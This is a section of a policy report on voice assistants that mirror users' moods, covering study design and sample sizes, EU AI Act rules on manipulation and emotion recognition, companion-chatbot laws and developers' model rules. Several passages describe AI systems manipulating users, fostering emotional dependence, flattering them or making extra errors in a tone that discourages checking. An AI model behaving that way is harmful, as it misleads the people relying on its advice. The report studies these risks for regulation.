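A developer could largely settle whether mirroring makes people trust a particular product too much by running an experiment that varies both whether the voice mirrors the user's mood and whether its answers are right. Participants would first watch something worrying, since a calm person gives the system little to mirror. They would then ask about invented medicines, so that nobody left with a false belief about a real one. Each participant would hear one right and one wrong answer in random order, decide whether to act on each, and earn a bonus for deciding well. They could also check an answer in a leaflet, which would take some time. Both groups would hear the same wording, but in the comparison group the voice would mirror another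 participant's mood instead of the listener's.

Suppose people accept 70% of wrong answers without mirroring, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 80%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power. They correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, where 0.75 is the average of the two rates:

people per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 293

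That makes about 586 people in all, if each judges one wrong answer. Most of the experiments on mirroring had fewer than 100.

Asking each person about more wrong answers reduces the number of people a study needs, but the reduction is limited because some people accept nearly everything. If the correlation between the same person's decisions were 0.3, a study that asked each person about four wrong answers would need about 140 people per group, and no number of extra questions would bring that below 88. People who caught several errors might also become warier than they would be at home.

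Other questions need different numbers. The table assumes each person judges one answer, so the rows that compare right and wrong answers need four groups instead of two.

| What the developer wants to establish | People per group |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers rises from 70% to 80% | 293 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers rises from 70% to 75% | about 1,250 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers rises from 70% to 80%, while right answers stay at 90% | about 430 |
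| The same rise for wrong answers is larger than a rise from 90% to 95% for right ones | about 1,590 |
| Any rise for wrong answers is below 10 points, when there is really none | about 330 |

The last row matters most when deciding whether to release. A small study that finds no significant difference does not show that mirroring is safe, so the developer should set the largest acceptable rise in advance and recruit enough people to rule it out. For medical advice, a limit of 10 points is probably too high, and ruling out a 5-point rise would take about 1,320 people per group.

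The test uses prepared answers, so the developer would also need to check the live system's accuracy by asking it the same factual questions in calm, frightened and confident voices, with mirroring on and off, and counting the errors.

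## What laws, standards and developers' rules say about mirroring

A developer could run such a test before releasing a mirroring voice, but none of the rules described below clearly requires one. Lawmakers have mostly addressed related subjects: manipulation, software that recognises emotions, and chatbots that act as companions. Whether these rules cover a mirroring assistant often depends much more on how its software works or how its maker advertises it than on how it affects the user's judgement.

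### The EU's AI Act and its timetable

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering mirroring. It bans some uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", for which developers must meet requirements such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the Act's transparency duties apply regardless of a system's risk class.

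In 2026 the EU changed the timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
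| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |

The Omnibus also gave developers of older systems extra time to mark synthetic content as artificial. AKOS, Slovenia's regulator, points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extension does not cover the other transparency duties. As of December 2026, then, a company that reads emotions from its customers' voices must tell them so, but has another year to meet the high-risk requirements.

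### When influence counts as manipulation

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. All of these conditions must be met, according to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

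Suppose the assistant wrongly tells the woman that the cold remedy is safe, in a voice as tense as her own, and her father ends up in hospital. The harm is significant, but the technique is harder to classify. The Commission says subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, and it includes sounds too subtle to notice. A matched tone is audible, but most people in the avatar experiments didn't notice that the avatar was copying them. The tone might instead count as purposefully manipulative, like the Commission's example of background audio that raises users' anxiety until it leads to significant harm.

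The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it also covers a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, as a speech-to-speech model conceivably could. The Commission exempts incidental manipulation, provided that the developer has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

The main obstacle is causation, because a regulator would have to show that the tone, and not just the wrong answer, was likely to change the woman's decision. The Commission wants such judgements to draw on existing scientific knowledge, but the experiments on mirroring offer little help. The authoritative voice in the Mandarin experiment would make a much stronger case, but it did not mirror anyone.

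Even a proven effect might be too small to count as a material distortion, because the Commission excludes minor effects on decisions. In the invented example, the person who trusts readily accepted three more wrong answers per hundred with mirroring, which may look minor for one person. If a million such people each asked a hundred medical questions, they would accept three million more wrong answers. The Commission considers how many people are affected when it judges how significant a harm is, but it is less clear that a small effect on each person can become a material distortion because many people are affected.

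The wrong answer alone would probably not break the ban. A system that incidentally gives false information may fall outside it, particularly if the developer has explained the system's limits and the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive subjects such as health. A mirroring assistant sold for medical advice is therefore more likely to fall under the ban than one sold for film recommendations.

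Companion apps are more likely targets. The Commission gives the example of an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. It also warns about humanlike systems that simulate emotional responses and foster unhealthy attachment in children. Lonely adults get less specific protection, because the Act's separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social and economic situation does not, according to the Commission, cover ordinary loneliness. Exploiting loneliness could still breach the general ban on manipulation.

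The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions if it is open about how the system works and leaves people free to weigh the information. A developer that told users about mirroring would therefore be in a better legal position, even if users still accepted just as many wrong answers.

### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the workplace ban protects workers, not customers. A call centre may use voice software to track its customers' emotions, subject to the other rules, but it breaks the law if it uses the software to track its staff's emotions. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists this use on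 call centre staff in *Prohibited practices*.

A company that sells a general-purpose voice model may not know where its customers will use it. The European Commission suggests that such a company prohibit the banned uses in its terms and act if it learns that a customer is breaking those terms.

The ban matters for tutoring, where there is better evidence than in most areas that mirroring helps people. An automated tutor that inferred from a pupil's voice that she was discouraged, and softened its own voice in response, would probably be illegal in an EU school. A robot like Nico, which shifted its pitch towards the pupil's, would probably still be allowed, because it can match pitch without inferring emotions.

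### A sad customer on the phone

What a company owes its customers depends on the same distinction. Suppose a man phones an airline to cancel a trip because his mother has died. He speaks slowly and quietly, and the airline's voice assistant answers slowly and quietly too.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's voice or face. The most detailed guidance on this definition is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026). The table applies the definition to four ways the assistant could have arrived at its tone.

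| How the assistant chooses a slow, quiet voice | Emotion recognition? | What the caller has a right to know |
|---|---|---|
| It measures his speed and loudness and copies them by formula | Probably not | That he is talking to an AI |
| It labels his voice "sad" and looks up a voice for sad callers | Yes | That he is talking to an AI, and that it recognises emotions |
| It finds the word "funeral" in a transcript | Probably not, since words alone are not normally biometric data | That he is talking to an AI |
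| It uses a speech-to-speech model with no emotion labels | Unclear | At least that he is talking to an AI |

The Act doesn't cover the formula because it excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures or features of a voice, such as whispering, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. The system with the label does infer one. It closely resembles an example in the draft, in which a call centre analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to tell whether they are happy or angry. The airline could not avoid the rules by calling the label an "attitude". Slow, quiet speech can be a sign of emotion or of fatigue, but the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so the system would fall outside the definition if its label were "tired".

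With a speech-to-speech model, much depends on the system's purpose, which under the Act is defined partly by what its maker writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that advertised a voice able to hear sadness would find it hard to deny that the system infers emotions. The draft also covers inferences that a system has learned to make from data, so a company cannot rely only on the fact that nobody wrote a rule for making them. Google's descriptions of affective dialog could be read either way.

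If the system does recognise emotions, the airline must tell the caller, because it is the organisation using the system. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines of 20 July 2026 that people must get this information clearly and no later than their first exposure to the system. The airline may give it aloud, and the Act does not require it to explain why it uses the system. A recorded sentence such as "This call uses emotion recognition" would probably be enough, but the caller would not learn from it that the voice would match his mood.

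The notice does not make the practice lawful under data protection law either. Fosch-Villaronga, Sears and Zard (2023) note that the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not expressly list emotion data among the kinds that need special protection. They argue that this leaves people less well protected and developers unsure how to comply.

All four assistants could produce the same sound and may have the same effect on the caller's trust. The law treats them differently because the duty to tell people about emotion recognition exists mainly to protect privacy. Oddly, this means an assistant that recognises a caller's anger in order to stay calm faces more regulation than one that copies the caller's shouting without recognising the anger.

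### A standard for emulated empathy

The engineers' association IEEE published its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (IEEE 7014) in 2024 to guide designers from a system's development to its retirement. According to the IEEE working group, the standard covers systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. Designers who follow it should put human flourishing first and protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation.

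Because the standard covers simulated emotion, it could apply to an assistant that sounds sad even if it hasn't inferred that anyone else is sad. The standard would then cover the airline's formula as well as its classifier. But designers could meet a general aim, such as protecting users from exploitation, in many ways, and such an aim does not limit how many wrong answers users accept.

A newer companion document, IEEE 7014.1, covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or "empathic partners". The IEEE board approved it in February 2026 (IEEE, 2026). It is a recommended practice, which IEEE treats as weaker than a standard with mandatory requirements.

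Companies follow both documents voluntarily unless a contract or law requires them to. Following them also doesn't automatically count as complying with the AI Act. The Act presumes a high-risk system compliant only if it meets "harmonised" European standards, and by October 2026 the European Parliament's researchers could list only one such standard, on quality management.

### Companion rules in China, California and New York

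China regulates emotional interaction more directly. Its internet regulator and four other government bodies published interim measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. In *China's new AI rules*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the measures to worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among children and older people.

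In a consultation draft of December 2025, the regulator proposed to stop providers from using emotional traps to draw users into unreasonable decisions. This comes closer to addressing overreliance than anything in the EU's rules on emotion recognition. The draft also proposed that providers assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and step in when either became extreme. A provider of a voice companion might need to infer emotions from users' voices to do this, which the EU treats as high-risk.

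California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires this notice where a reasonable person might be misled, and also requires break reminders every three hours for users the operator knows are children.

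New York's definition of an AI companion covers only systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It mentions software that recognises emotions, including from the voice, but an assistant that only matched its user's tone would not meet it.

California's law exempts smart speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce output likely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that answered a grieving person in a grieving voice might lose the exemption. Its operator would then need a crisis plan and might also have to remind the user that the voice is artificial, but the speaker could still match the user's mood. Both states exempt customer-service systems, so neither law would help the airline's caller.

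### What developers ask of their own models

Developers also publish documents on how their models should behave, which they can revise at any time. These documents have focused more on what a model asserts than on how it sounds.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users or simply agree with them. A model may empathise with someone's reasons for holding a view, but the facts in its answer should not depend on how the person phrased the question. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage discouraging behaviour likely to make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Under these rules, an assistant could acknowledge the woman's fear about the tablets but would have to give her the facts it would give a calm user. The rules do not settle whether it should also sound afraid. A model that followed them would avoid the extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues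 found when users were sad.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic wants Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and not to flatter them or try to maximise engagement or reliance. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping them find support elsewhere. Claude should also express no more confidence than it has.

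If Anthropic's rule on emotional appeals were applied strictly to speech, it would count against an assistant using a tense voice to discuss two medicines that were safe together, because the tone would suggest a danger that did not exist. The rule would allow the same voice if the danger were real. The assistant would then have to match its tone to the facts instead of the user's mood, which is close to the opposite of mirroring.

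The guides that companies write for voice developers cover pace, warmth and listening sounds in much more detail than the risk that users will trust the assistant too much. OpenAI's fractions tutor, with its neutral "mm-hm", is a rare exception. An assistant could follow its maker's rules on facts and tone and still make a mistake in a voice that discourages the user from checking.

### Who has to measure reliance

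Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee them stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement applies only from December 2027, and it protects the airline's supervisors more than its callers. The Act's risk-management requirements might lead a careful developer to test callers too, and the European Commission mentions prior testing as one way to reduce manipulative effects. But neither requires developers to compare how many wrong answers people accept with and without mirroring.

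Other rules call for different kinds of assessment. According to Latham & Watkins, China's ethics-review rules of March 2026 require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. From July 2027, California will require operators to report annually on how they handle suicidal users. OpenAI's voluntary test of GPT-Live for emotional reliance scores the model's replies, not the user's beliefs.

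Technical standards could still add a requirement, since the EU's standards bodies have not finished most of the standards for high-risk systems. It would apply only to assistants that the law counts as recognising emotions.

### Whether mirroring needs rules of its own

People who think existing law is enough can point to European consumer law. According to the European Commission's guidelines, an authority has to prove only that a commercial practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. If an airline's assistant used a sympathetic voice to talk a grieving man out of a refund, a regulator could act without any law on mirroring.

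A special rule for mirroring would also have little evidence behind it, because few experiments have found that mirroring makes people follow advice more. It could deprive pupils of a better tutor or discourage sceptics from taking good advice. It would also be hard to write, because a speech-to-speech model may mirror its users even if nobody designed it to.

Deception law is harder to apply to mirroring because it works best against misleading claims, and matching a user's tone involves no explicit claim. Consumer law mainly concerns commercial decisions, and whether to ring a pharmacist about tablets someone already has may not count as one. Users who don't notice the mirroring won't complain about it. The developer can best compare its product with and without mirroring, but has little commercial reason to do so if users prefer the worse adviser, as they did in the experiment on financial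 advice.

On the present evidence, these points support a duty to test assistants more strongly than they support a ban. For assistants that advise on health, money or safety, a trial of about 600 to 2,600 people would be a modest cost for a company with millions of users. But limiting the duty to mirroring would make little sense, because an authoritative tone or a long explanation may mislead people more. A rule could instead require companies to test how a voice's whole manner affects people's acceptance of wrong answers. The airline would then face the same test whether its assistant had inferred the man's grief or only copied how fast he spoke.
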